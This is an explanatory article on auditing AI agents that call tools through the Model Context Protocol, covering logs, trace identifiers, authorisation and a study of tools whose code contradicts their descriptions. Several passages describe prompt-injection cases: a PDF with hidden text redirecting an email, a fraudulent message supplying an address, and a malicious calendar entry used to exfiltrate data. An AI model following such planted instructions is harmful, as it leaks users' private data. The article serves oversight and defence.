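# Auditing AI agents through standard tool interfaces

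## What a standard tool interface is and what checking an agent means

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to make its next request, until the task ends or something stops it. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that other software offers, such as "send an email" or "search this database". Since late 2024, many developers have connected agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced. When agents call tools in a common format, anyone checking them has one kind of message to read, though it is harder to determine how much can be established from those messages.

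Agents need checking because they can act repeatedly without a person approving each step. If a chatbot drafts a bad letter, a person still decides whether to send it, but an agent can send the letter and then write more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) traces the risks specific to agents to this lack of human involvement, which allows several consequential actions to happen before anyone notices.

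### One request, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines three pieces of software that divide the work in MCP. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The host creates a separate client for each server and uses it to connect to that server.

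Suppose a user of such an application attaches a PDF and types "email this invoice to the customer". The host is connected to two servers, one for the address book and one for email.

Each MCP client first sends its server a `tools/list` request. The email server replies with a list of its tools, each with a name (such as `send_email`), a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool takes. The host merges the lists from all its servers and passes them to the model with the user's message. The model's only information about `send_email` is therefore text that the server's developer wrote.

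The user's sentence contains no email address, so the model first requests a search of the address book. On the next pass through the loop, with the address returned, the model's output names `send_email` and fills in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Because it uses "should" rather than "must", which would mark an obligation, a host that sends the email without asking anyone still complies.

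Then the MCP client sends the call. Without its version and identity fields, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "accounts@northfield.example",
      "subject": "Invoice 1042",
      "attachment": "invoice-1042.pdf"
    }
  }
}
```

The server must validate the arguments and control access. It then runs its own code, which presumably passes the message to a mail provider. If the server needs more input, such as the user's confirmation, it can return a request for it, and the MCP client repeats the call with the answer attached. Otherwise it returns a result, which here consists of text such as "Email sent" and a flag that marks success or failure. A malformed address would produce a failure with an explanation, which the host should pass to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again.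 In this case the call succeeds, the host adds the result to the conversation, and the model tells the user that the invoice has been sent. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage "for audit purposes".

### What the protocol replaced

Language models could call tools before MCP. OpenAI had offered function calling and ChatGPT plug-ins since 2023, but a connector for one vendor's product did not work in another's. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic's launch announcement of 25 November 2024, says this approach was hard to scale because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) quotes Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of the protocol's Python software, as saying that each new agent used to require building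 all of its tools from scratch.

Suppose 10 AI applications each need to reach 50 services. With a custom connector for every pair, developers have to write and maintain 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each service implements it once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. For N applications and M services, the difference is N × M − (N + M), here 440, and it grows with both numbers. An eleventh application, for example, needs one more implementation instead of 50 more connectors. A single application gains nothing, because the protocol requires 51 implementations instead of 50 connectors.

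This calculation somewhat overstates how much work the protocol saves, because real applications do not all connect to every service, and one implementation for a service with hundreds of functions can be a large job. But the protocol still reduces the work, and it does the same for anyone who wants to inspect the traffic, since five hundred separate connectors can record calls in five hundred different ways.

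Anthropic's rivals adopted MCP quickly, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded within the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to the maintainers' notice of the move (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the same maintainers still make the technical decisions, while the foundation's board handles budgets and approves new projects.

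The figures for MCP's use come from its own promoters. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put monthly downloads at close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put them at over 400 million and described this as a fourfold increase within the year. The December count covers only the Python and TypeScript kits, while the maintainers' July count also includes Go and C#, so comparing the two does not give a reliable growth rate. Downloads are also a poor measure of use because automated build systems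 fetch the same library repeatedly. Still, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support MCP in their products, which makes it common enough for its records to matter.

### Logging, auditing and verifying

Logging is recording what happened. An email server logs when it adds a line to a file recording that `send_email` was called at 14:02, with the recipient's address and the attachment. Auditing is examining such records against a standard. If the company requires a manager to approve every invoice above £5,000, the auditor takes the 14:02 record, looks up the invoice amount and looks for the approval. Verifying is establishing a fact without having to trust the party that reports it. The server produced the 14:02 record, so an auditor who doubts it has to check another source, such as the customer's inbox, to see whether the invoice arrived.

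A company can log everything without auditing any of it. Even a thorough audit can rely on a log that nobody has verified, which is probably usual for software.

Chan and colleagues also discuss real-time monitoring, in which software examines an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Monitoring doesn't require stored records, which matters to businesses that don't want a provider keeping copies of confidential work. But it catches only the problems that the software can recognise at the time. A log lets an investigator later look into questions that nobody had thought of when the agent acted.

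### Five questions about one email

Suppose the customer calls a week later. No invoice has arrived, and a competitor has mentioned seeing the prices. The investigator has to find out five things.

A record of what an agent called consists of a tool name and its arguments, such as `send_email` with a certain address and file. The MCP client and the server both handled that message, so either could have kept it. Two servers may each offer a tool called `send_email`, so the name alone doesn't identify which one received the call.

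Checking an agent can also mean asking on whose authority it acted. The user who asked for the email may have had no right to send invoices. The agent may also have used a shared company account, so that the mail provider's records point to the company rather than a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, as long as authorised parties can access it when they need to.

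Tracing identity is particularly hard for large organisations. Jason Keirstead, a security executive whom Olvera interviewed, called it "a total disaster" for a company in which 100,000 employees' machines reach many kinds of systems through MCP. He pointed out that an ordinary service account belongs to a program that does the same thing every day, whereas an agent's actions vary. Several copies of one agent working side by side also share a model name, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy.

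Checking an agent also means finding out what effect its actions had. "Email sent" in a tool's result means only that the server returned those words. The message may have bounced, landed in a spam folder, or reached a stranger who now knows the prices. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues expect a tool provider's logs to give more insight into the tool's impact, and the logs of the deployer (the company that runs the agent) to give more insight into how the tool affects the agent's overall behaviour. Neither log records what happens in the competitor's inbox.

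An auditor needs to check whether the record is complete and unaltered. The log may show one email when the agent sent two. An employee who typed the wrong address into the address book could have deleted a line to hide the mistake, or the firm that sells the agent could have deleted it to protect its reputation. Gaps can also be innocent, such as when a provider deletes its logs after a fixed period at its customers' request.

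*Why did the agent do it?* The address book may list two firms called Northfield. The PDF may contain hidden text that instructs any AI system reading it to use another address. Or the user may have named the wrong customer earlier in the conversation. Each of these can lead to an identical `tools/call` message, so any evidence of which one happened is in the rest of the trace, the ordered record of the run with the model's outputs and the tools' results. Even a full trace records only what went into the model and what came out. Chan and colleagues use "explainability" for understanding why a system generated a particular output, and distinguish it from "visibility", which is information about who uses agents, where, how and why.

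### Two views of the interface

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats adequate visibility into AI agents as a priority for developers and regulators, and judges that visibility is currently limited. People disagree about how much a shared tool interface can improve it.

The reasoning in the two papers by Chan and colleagues supports auditing agents at the tool interface, although neither paper is about MCP and the one on visibility came out before the protocol existed. An agent affects the outside world by sending requests to other systems, and both the deployer and the tool provider can see those requests, log them or watch them as they arrive. The deployer can attach an identifier to each request, and a tool provider may refuse a request whose identifier lacks some assurance about the agent's security. The later paper uses the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols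 outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. It compares training the model to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work however a driver learnt to drive.

On this view, a common protocol is a channel that carries a great deal of agent traffic. A gateway, a program between clients and servers, can log or refuse calls from any developer's agents. The July 2026 revision of MCP made this easier by putting tool names in message headers.

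The same papers describe several difficulties. As agents take over more of what people do, records of an agent's activity come close to recording its user's life, and governments or deployers could abuse them. Someone who runs a downloadable model on private hardware bypasses the deployer. Agent identifiers are useful only where other parties recognise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than infrastructure in other areas.

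Sceptics argue that a tool call is a request, and requests are only part of what an agent does. MCP's own documents support this. The overview from Model Context Protocol limits the standard to the exchange of context between programs and leaves each application to decide how it uses its model. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. This restriction is reasonable, since an email server doesn't need to read the user's other discussions. But without the full conversation, the server can't determine or record whether the user asked for the email.

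Some actions don't go through MCP. A host can have its own functions, and an agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, can send the invoice by running a program. The log then contains a command instead of the email and address an investigator would look for.

For the Northfield invoice, a decent log at the interface would show within minutes that the email went to the wrong address, but not whether the cause was a duplicate entry or a hidden instruction. The two camps could agree on this and every other fact about the messages. They disagree about how much of what agents do, and of what can go wrong, passes through named tools with readable arguments. That share is likely to be high for an agent with a dozen packaged tools and much lower for one with a command line.

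## What the Model Context Protocol records and what it leaves to others

MCP defines the messages that programs exchange, including the fields in a tool call, but doesn't define a record of them. Whether any of those fields are saved depends on each program that handles the call. An auditor therefore has to know both what a saved message would contain and whether any program saved it.

### A tool call, field by field

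Suppose Northfield's accounts clerk emails to say that invoice 1042 never arrived, and the user tells the assistant to sort it out. The agent reads the mailbox, looks up Northfield in the address book and sends the invoice again. If the mail server is remote, the client sends the last of these calls over HTTP:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
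Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "accounts@northfield.example",
      "subject": "Invoice 1042",
      "attachment": "invoice-1042.pdf"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
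      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "office-assistant", "version": "3.2"
      },
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e04b95fd2486ea03b6f21d98c5a47-3fa9c2716be0d845-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The headers are above the blank line, and network equipment can read them without parsing the body. The `_meta` block contains information about the call itself.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Main limit |
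|---|---|---|
| `name` and `arguments` | What the agent called | Doesn't identify the server |
| `id` | Whether the record is complete, by pairing calls with results | Clients can reuse numbers |
| `Authorization` | On whose authority | Usually identifies an application, not an agent |
| `clientInfo` | On whose authority, weakly | The client writes it |
| `traceparent` | Whether the record is complete, and partly why the agent acted | Optional |
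| `protocolVersion` and `clientCapabilities` | None directly | Show how to read the other fields |

An auditor can learn less from a tool's name when the tool does several things. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, argues that one `manage_cart` tool that creates, edits, empties and checks out a shopping cart is harder to audit than four narrow tools. A server can include its own name in its results, but the Model Context Protocol doesn't guarantee that these names are unique, so a useful log also needs the server's network address.

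The `id` matches a result to its call. A client can reuse an `id` only when it is no longer waiting for the answer, but two clients can use the same one at the same time. A client must repeat a call under a new `id` if the connection breaks before the result arrives or if the server has asked for the user's confirmation. An auditor who finds two `send_email` calls to Northfield may therefore be looking at one email that needed confirmation, one that the client retried, or two separate emails.

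The result's `resultType` field helps to separate these cases. It is "input_required" if the server was waiting for an answer and "complete" otherwise. But a retry after a broken connection may have sent a second copy of the request. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect.

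Errors also help show what effect a call had. An "Unknown tool" error means that no tool ran, but a result with `isError` set to true may come from a tool that failed partway through.

The program that made the call may name itself in `clientInfo`, a field that clients "should" include but can omit. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the part of the specification that defines the field, states that the protocol doesn't verify the name and advises servers not to rely on it for security decisions. A hostile program can therefore call itself "office-assistant".

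The `Authorization` header is better evidence. It contains an access token, a string that an authorisation server (often the company's login system) issues to an approved application. The mail server can check the token, so it doesn't have to rely on what the caller claims. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an analysis by the security vendor Tigera, objects that the host application holds this credential, so 200 agents behind one host share a single identity. Tigera argues that an investigator can therefore establish which client misused a token, but not which agent did so or on whose behalf. The claim about the user seems too strong, because a login system can include the user's identity in the token, but the claim about the agent is right.

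Some calls have no token, because the specification's authorisation rules are recommended ("should") but not required for servers reached over HTTP. A local server, which exchanges messages with the client through the operating system's standard input and output (stdio), gets its credentials from its environment instead.

The Model Context Protocol defines no field for the time of a tool call, the conversation it belongs to or the reason for it. Whoever saves the message has to add the time from their own clock.

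### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous version, a client opened its connection with a handshake in which it sent its name, protocol version and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later call. An investigator with the server's log could read one session's calls in order.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the handshake and the session. Each request now contains the version and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, and companies can spread traffic over many machines without sharing session data between them. This helps auditors because a single saved call can now include the client's stated name, which they previously had to get from the handshake. But the session identifier that grouped calls no longer exists, and the specification forbids servers to treat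 an open connection as a substitute.

Sessions were of limited use anyway. Each covered one client and one server, so the Northfield agent would have had separate sessions for its mail and its address book. The NSA guidance, published two months before the revision, also notes that the protocol had never defined how to link a session to an identity.

A server that needs to keep state between calls can return a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. An auditor can follow that handle through an ordinary log of arguments, from the creation of the basket to the payment. The three Northfield calls need no handle, so an auditor can't connect them this way.

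The new `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers let a gateway read a call's method and name without parsing the body. Servers must reject a call if its headers and body don't match, so a client can't show the gateway a harmless name and the server a different one.

A server's developer can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. The specification gives the example of the region where a database query runs, but advises against copying personal data, so an email recipient's address should stay in the body. A gateway that logs only headers will then record that the assistant sent an email, but not to whom. Local servers that use stdio have no HTTP headers to log.

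The revision also tightened authorisation. Clients must now check any issuer name in a login response against the issuer they expected. This guards against an attack in which a client sends a login code to the wrong server. Clients also can't reuse credentials with a different authorisation server.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the protocol, also lets administrators grant access to MCP servers through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. Employees get the servers they need when they log in and don't have to approve each one (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). This should make it much easier to establish who had permission to reach the mail server on a given day, but other records are needed to show whether an agent used that permission and for what.

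### Why the Logging feature was never an audit log

The maintainers deprecated the protocol's Logging feature in the same revision. It let a server send the client messages while working on a request, each with one of eight severity levels from "debug" to "emergency". For example, a mail server might send a warning that an attachment was unusually large.

An audit log needs an entry for every relevant action, and the people being audited shouldn't be able to switch it off. The protocol's logging feature was useful for debugging, but it met neither condition. The server's developer chose what to report, so a server could handle a thousand calls without sending a log message. The client chose the minimum severity. According to the Model Context Protocol schema reference, a server in the current version can't send log messages for a request unless the client has asked for them on that request.

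New local servers should write to stderr, the text stream that programs use for error messages, instead of using Logging. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for software that reports on its own activity. According to Jaiswal, Logging is being removed because it duplicated more capable tools. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, expects the change to help companies build a searchable trace of every call from an agent to a tool. That depends on companies setting up OpenTelemetry, since text on stderr is lost unless someone saves it. Auditors lose little from the removal of Logging, which will keep working until at least 28 July 2027.

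### Trace identifiers and OpenTelemetry

The `traceparent` field in the example follows W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing an identifier from one program to the next. It has four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The 32-digit string identifies the whole trace, which could cover everything the agent did for the user's request.
- The 16-digit string identifies the operation that made this particular call.
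- `01` means that the caller may have recorded the trace.

Each participating program keeps the 32-digit trace identifier and puts its own 16-digit identifier on the requests it sends. Someone who later collects the records can see which operations belong together and which ones led to others.

The release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026) says that several development kits and tools were already passing trace information. The revision standardized the field names so that a trace can run from the host through the client and server to any system the server calls. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation for code in Docker's agent software, describes a working example that joins requests between client and server into a single trace.

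OpenTelemetry provides a format for the records. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start and end times, parent operation and named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for the call to the model, whose output may include a tool call. A separate span covers the tool's execution. An auditor with both spans can check whether the program ran the tool call that the model generated.

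Conventions fix the names of the attributes so that the same query works on different vendors' products. The conventions for MCP are not yet stable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that they were added in version 1.39 and still had "Development" status in May 2026. They have since moved to a separate repository for generative AI, which TrueFoundry, another vendor, also describes as in development. Names can therefore change between releases. When version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, for example, a saved query for the old name would have missed any records that used the new one.

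The conventions leave a tool's arguments and results out of traces by default, because they can contain confidential data. A default trace of the Northfield call might therefore show that `send_email` ran for 400 milliseconds without an error, but omit the address. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces. A sample is enough for an engineer who wants to know why a service is slow, but an auditor may need a trace that the system discarded.

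### Three records of one errand

Suppose the Northfield agent's calls pass through a company gateway to two remote servers, one for mail and one for the address book. Suppose also that every program keeps a full copy of whatever it handles, which is a generous assumption.

| Information | Host | Gateway | Mail server | Address-book server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Yes | No | No | No |
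| `read_mailbox` and its result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `find_contact` and its result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `send_email` and its result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model's text between calls | Yes | No | No | No |
| The mail provider's full reply | No | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the invoice went to the wrong address again. Without a shared trace identifier, the investigator has to match the records by tool name, arguments and time. If all the records include the arguments, the recipient's address will usually identify the right entry, although two agents may have written to the same customer.

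Matching a call to its log entry is much harder if the gateway logged only headers. If the company's agents make *r* calls to `send_email` per second and the two clocks differ by up to *d* seconds in either direction, the matching entry can be anywhere in a window of 2*d* seconds, which contains about 2*dr* calls. At a large company with five calls a second and clocks that differ by up to two seconds, each call has about 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 candidates.

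The host creates a shared identifier when the user makes the request and attaches it to all three calls. If the gateway and both servers save it, a single search returns every entry for the errand. The investigator might find that `find_contact` returned the correct address but `send_email` used a different one that appeared in the clerk's message. That would suggest that the agent copied the address from the message, and that the message may have been fraudulent. The mail server's own log contains the message and the reply, but not the lookup that returned a different address.

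Matching log entries by trace identifier fails wherever a program drops the identifier or doesn't save it. It also fails to link tool calls if the host starts a new trace for each one, because the calls then have different identifiers. The specification provides no way to authenticate `traceparent`, so a dishonest client can invent a value or copy someone else's. Trace identifiers help cooperative parties find each other's entries, but protecting those entries against tampering requires signed records.

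If a company can keep only one good log, the gateway is probably the best place for it, because calls to every server behind the gateway pass through there. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that both Microsoft and the NSA favour putting audit logging in a layer in front of the servers. An investigator would still need the host's log for the user's instruction and for anything the agent did outside MCP.

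### Google Cloud's audit logs

Google offers remote MCP servers for its cloud services, such as the BigQuery database, and provides audit logs for them. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers can find the entries by filtering for a service name that ends in `/mcp`. An investigator can then distinguish calls made through the protocol from other uses of the same service without guessing.

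Calls that need permission to change administrative settings go into Google's Admin Activity log, while calls that need permission to read or write data, or to read administrative settings, go into its Data Access log. For MCP, Google leaves the Data Access log off by default because it can become very large. Customers who switch it on may have to pay for the extra volume.

An agent could therefore read or change customer records without leaving an entry in the MCP Data Access log, unless someone had already enabled the log. Google's reason is understandable, since an agent can make many reads in a single task. But turning on the log after an incident won't recover the missing entries.

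Google writes these entries to the project whose data the agent accessed. This is convenient for the data's owner, but a company investigating an agent that worked across several projects has to collect the entries from each project.

### Passing on an identifier and keeping a record

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article of 30 September 2026 for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Duraphe writes that the July revision improved access control by letting companies grant and revoke an agent's access centrally. Duraphe criticises MCP for having no built-in standard for tracing or logging, so a company may be unable to establish what an agent did or who authorised it after an incident.

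The criticism is partly out of date on tracing. The specification now names the fields that carry a trace identifier and fixes their format, so two companies that follow it can join their records without agreeing on anything else first. But Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change applies only when a program passes on trace context, and it doesn't require any program to do so. A client that never sends `traceparent` still complies, and so does a server that receives it and discards it.

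Duraphe is right about logging. The specification recommends logging tool usage but doesn't define which fields the log should contain or how long to keep it. As a result, many implementations omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational data, according to the NSA guidance. The guidance recommends logs that capture a traceable sequence of actions across sessions and include source information from HTTP headers. The July revision makes such logs easier to build but doesn't require companies to keep any log.

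The MCP specification only recommends logging, although it requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call a tool. A message format can't force anyone to keep a file, and MCP's documentation, quoted by the NSA, acknowledges a similar limit: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". But this doesn't explain why logging is optional, because the specification can't enforce the duties it does impose either. Requiring logs would at least give customers something to test before they buy. However, a universal rule would also apply to a hobbyist's weather tool and would create many more copies of private data. A duty to keep records may fit better in a contract or a law that applies to particular companies.

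### Servers on older versions

These changes help only where both sides of a connection have adopted them. McLuckie wrote the day before the release that most enterprises were running the November 2025 version. Kearns warns that a company's installed development kit may need an upgrade, code changes or an explicit setting to support the new version. Even Anthropic said on release day that support in its Claude products was still rolling out.

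In older traffic, the client's name appears only in the opening handshake, so a log that begins partway through a connection won't contain it. An auditor may be able to group the calls by a session identifier. A gateway has to read the request body to find the tool's name, because the old version didn't require the `Mcp-Name` header. Trace identifiers may still be present, since some software passed them before the specification mentioned them.

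Authorisation also varies with the age of the server. According to Dhamsania's history of the protocol, the launch version of November 2024 had no authorisation framework, and the maintainers added one in March 2025. A server from those first months may have no record of who called it, because it did not require callers to identify themselves.

The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK reference gives 2025-03-26 as the protocol version to assume when a client doesn't state one. A log entry with that version may therefore come from a client that uses it or from one that stated no version.

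Many companies will have both old and new servers for some time. The Northfield agent might then leave a session identifier in the address book's log and a trace identifier in the mail server's log, and the investigator would again have to match entries by their timestamps.

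## Whether a tool does what its description says

Even if every program in the Northfield errand kept a full record, the investigator couldn't be sure from those records what `send_email` did with the invoice. That depended on the server's code, which none of the messages include. The model chose the tool without seeing that code, and an auditor may not be able to see it either, especially if the server runs on another company's machines.

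An auditor may not have the description that the model received. A tool call doesn't include it, and the Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its list of tools. The auditor therefore needs a saved copy of each version of the list to determine which description of `send_email` the model received on a given day.

The server's reply is weak evidence too. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports automated tests of public servers that produced 5,983 results without an error flag. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, classified 3,536 of them (59%) as containing errors. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because many popular servers need credentials that an automated test lacks. Still, an auditor who counts unflagged results as successes will often be wrong.

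### Defining the mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often a tool's description and code disagree. The team, at Fudan University in China, treats a tool *T* as a pair (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model can see: the tool's name, input schema and description. *C* is the code. The definition of description-code inconsistency (DCI) is:

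```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

A tool is inconsistent if its described functions differ from its real ones, or if running it has an effect the description doesn't disclose. Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. The label "claim" marks what *D* states or implies, and "act" marks what *C* does. ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in".

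Under the definition, a tool is inconsistent if its description claims a function the tool lacks, but the description may list side effects the tool doesn't have. This is sensible for safety, although a developer could meet the requirement on side effects by listing every possible one.

The taxonomy has two main types, mismatched functionality and undeclared side effects, with seven subtypes between them. The team illustrates them with variations on a file-search tool:

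| Main type | Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
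| Undeclared side effects | Resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared side effects | Changed state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the machine |
| Undeclared side effects | Data leak | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the query to an outside server |

Some of the published tools that the team examined differed seriously from their descriptions. One tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange was described as asking the user for approval first, but its code submitted the order directly. An auditor who read the description and found the call in a log would wrongly conclude that someone had approved the trade. Another tool, described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, uploaded the file to an external service. A third was described as simply echoing a message, but it added a secret key from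 the server's settings to its reply.

### How DCIChecker compares descriptions with code

DCIChecker, the team's program, analyzes tools without running them. It first scans a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts each tool's description. It then follows calls from the tool's main function to other functions in the same project, to a depth of three, and collects their code. It also lists sensitive calls, such as those that send network requests or read stored credentials, along with their arguments where it can work them out.

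In the second stage, DCIChecker gives the description and the collected code to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, under two prompts. The direct prompt asks whether the description and code are consistent, and the reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. The model answers each prompt with a label from the taxonomy and its reasons. If the two labels are identical, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even only in the subtype of inconsistency, an arbitration prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final label.

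The team used opposite prompts because language models tend to go along with the way someone phrases a question. The effect was large on 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand:

| Method | Precision (share of flagged tools that were inconsistent) | Recall (share of inconsistent tools flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
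| Both prompts with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

Arbitration settled 38% of these cases. The team also tested the full method on 560 pairs, half of them deliberately made inconsistent, and measured 98.50% precision and 93.93% recall. The method did worst on ambiguous descriptions, catching 26 of 40, perhaps because people also disagree about when a description is too vague.

Existing scanners found far fewer of the 197 inconsistent tools among the 400. Bandit, which looks for insecure Python code, flagged 34, and the best of the MCP security scanners flagged 50. The team's reconstruction of MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing descriptions with code, flagged 90. Most of these programs look for other problems, so the comparison mainly shows that a company can't rely on an ordinary security scan to find misleading descriptions.

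### One tool in ten

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. The tools came from 2,214 public servers, of which 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description to compare, so the flagged share of the 17,030 tools that could be checked was 11.20%.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of those checked. Most of the inconsistencies so far look more like poor documentation than hidden behaviour, and Shi and colleagues avoid attributing malice to individual developers. About 8% of the servers (183) account for 60% of the flagged tools, so a company that picks its servers carefully could avoid many of them.

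DCIChecker's recall across the full collection is roughly 83%, lower than the 97.46% measured on 400 hand-labelled tools. Half of those 400 were tools it had flagged, but in the full collection unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample had inconsistencies that it missed, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, it missed about 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 378 tools in the full collection. About 96% of its 1,907 flags, or 1,831, were correct, so recall is 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%, and about 13% of all the tools checked are inconsistent. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only five missed cases.

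The accuracy figures depend on the team's own judgement. Two authors labelled the 400 tools, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. DCIChecker's judge is a language model, and a hostile developer might be able to mislead it with comments in the code. The accuracy tests didn't cover this possibility.

The study also covers only Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Because DCIChecker analyses code without running it, it can miss behaviour that depends on settings or run-time data. It doesn't analyse the code of outside libraries either. A remote server's published source code may differ from the code its operator runs.

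### Tool annotations and their defaults

Developers can also describe a tool's risks in a form that software can read. MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025, and four of them are yes-or-no hints about behaviour:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user |
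| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change and destroy things, that repeating a call may do more damage, and that the tool reaches the outside world. But according to the Model Context Protocol's post on annotations, many servers omit annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

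A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat tool annotations like this one as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers first discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much to rely on them.

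In their post, the maintainers respond to Spahr-Summers by suggesting that hints can feed a policy engine, software that applies a company's rules to each call. A rule might require approval for destructive tools. The engine can compare the hint with other evidence, so the hint needn't be perfectly reliable.

This answer seems right for warnings but weak for reassurances. A client loses little by believing an unknown server's warning that its tool is destructive, since a false warning only adds one confirmation. If the same server marks a tool as read-only, the client needs other evidence before it can skip the confirmation, and with good enough evidence it hardly needs the hint. A false hint may be more useful to an auditor than to a client because, if saved with the tool list, it is evidence of what the server's operator told the client.

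### Risk from combinations of tools

Tools can be dangerous in combination even when each one is accurately annotated. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in a web page or email, collect private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine.

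The Northfield agent has all three capabilities with two tools. `read_mailbox` gives it both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can email the company. `send_email` lets it communicate externally. Both tools could have accurate descriptions and annotations. The risk comes from having them in the same session, so an auditor needs a list of every tool available to the agent, including those it didn't call.

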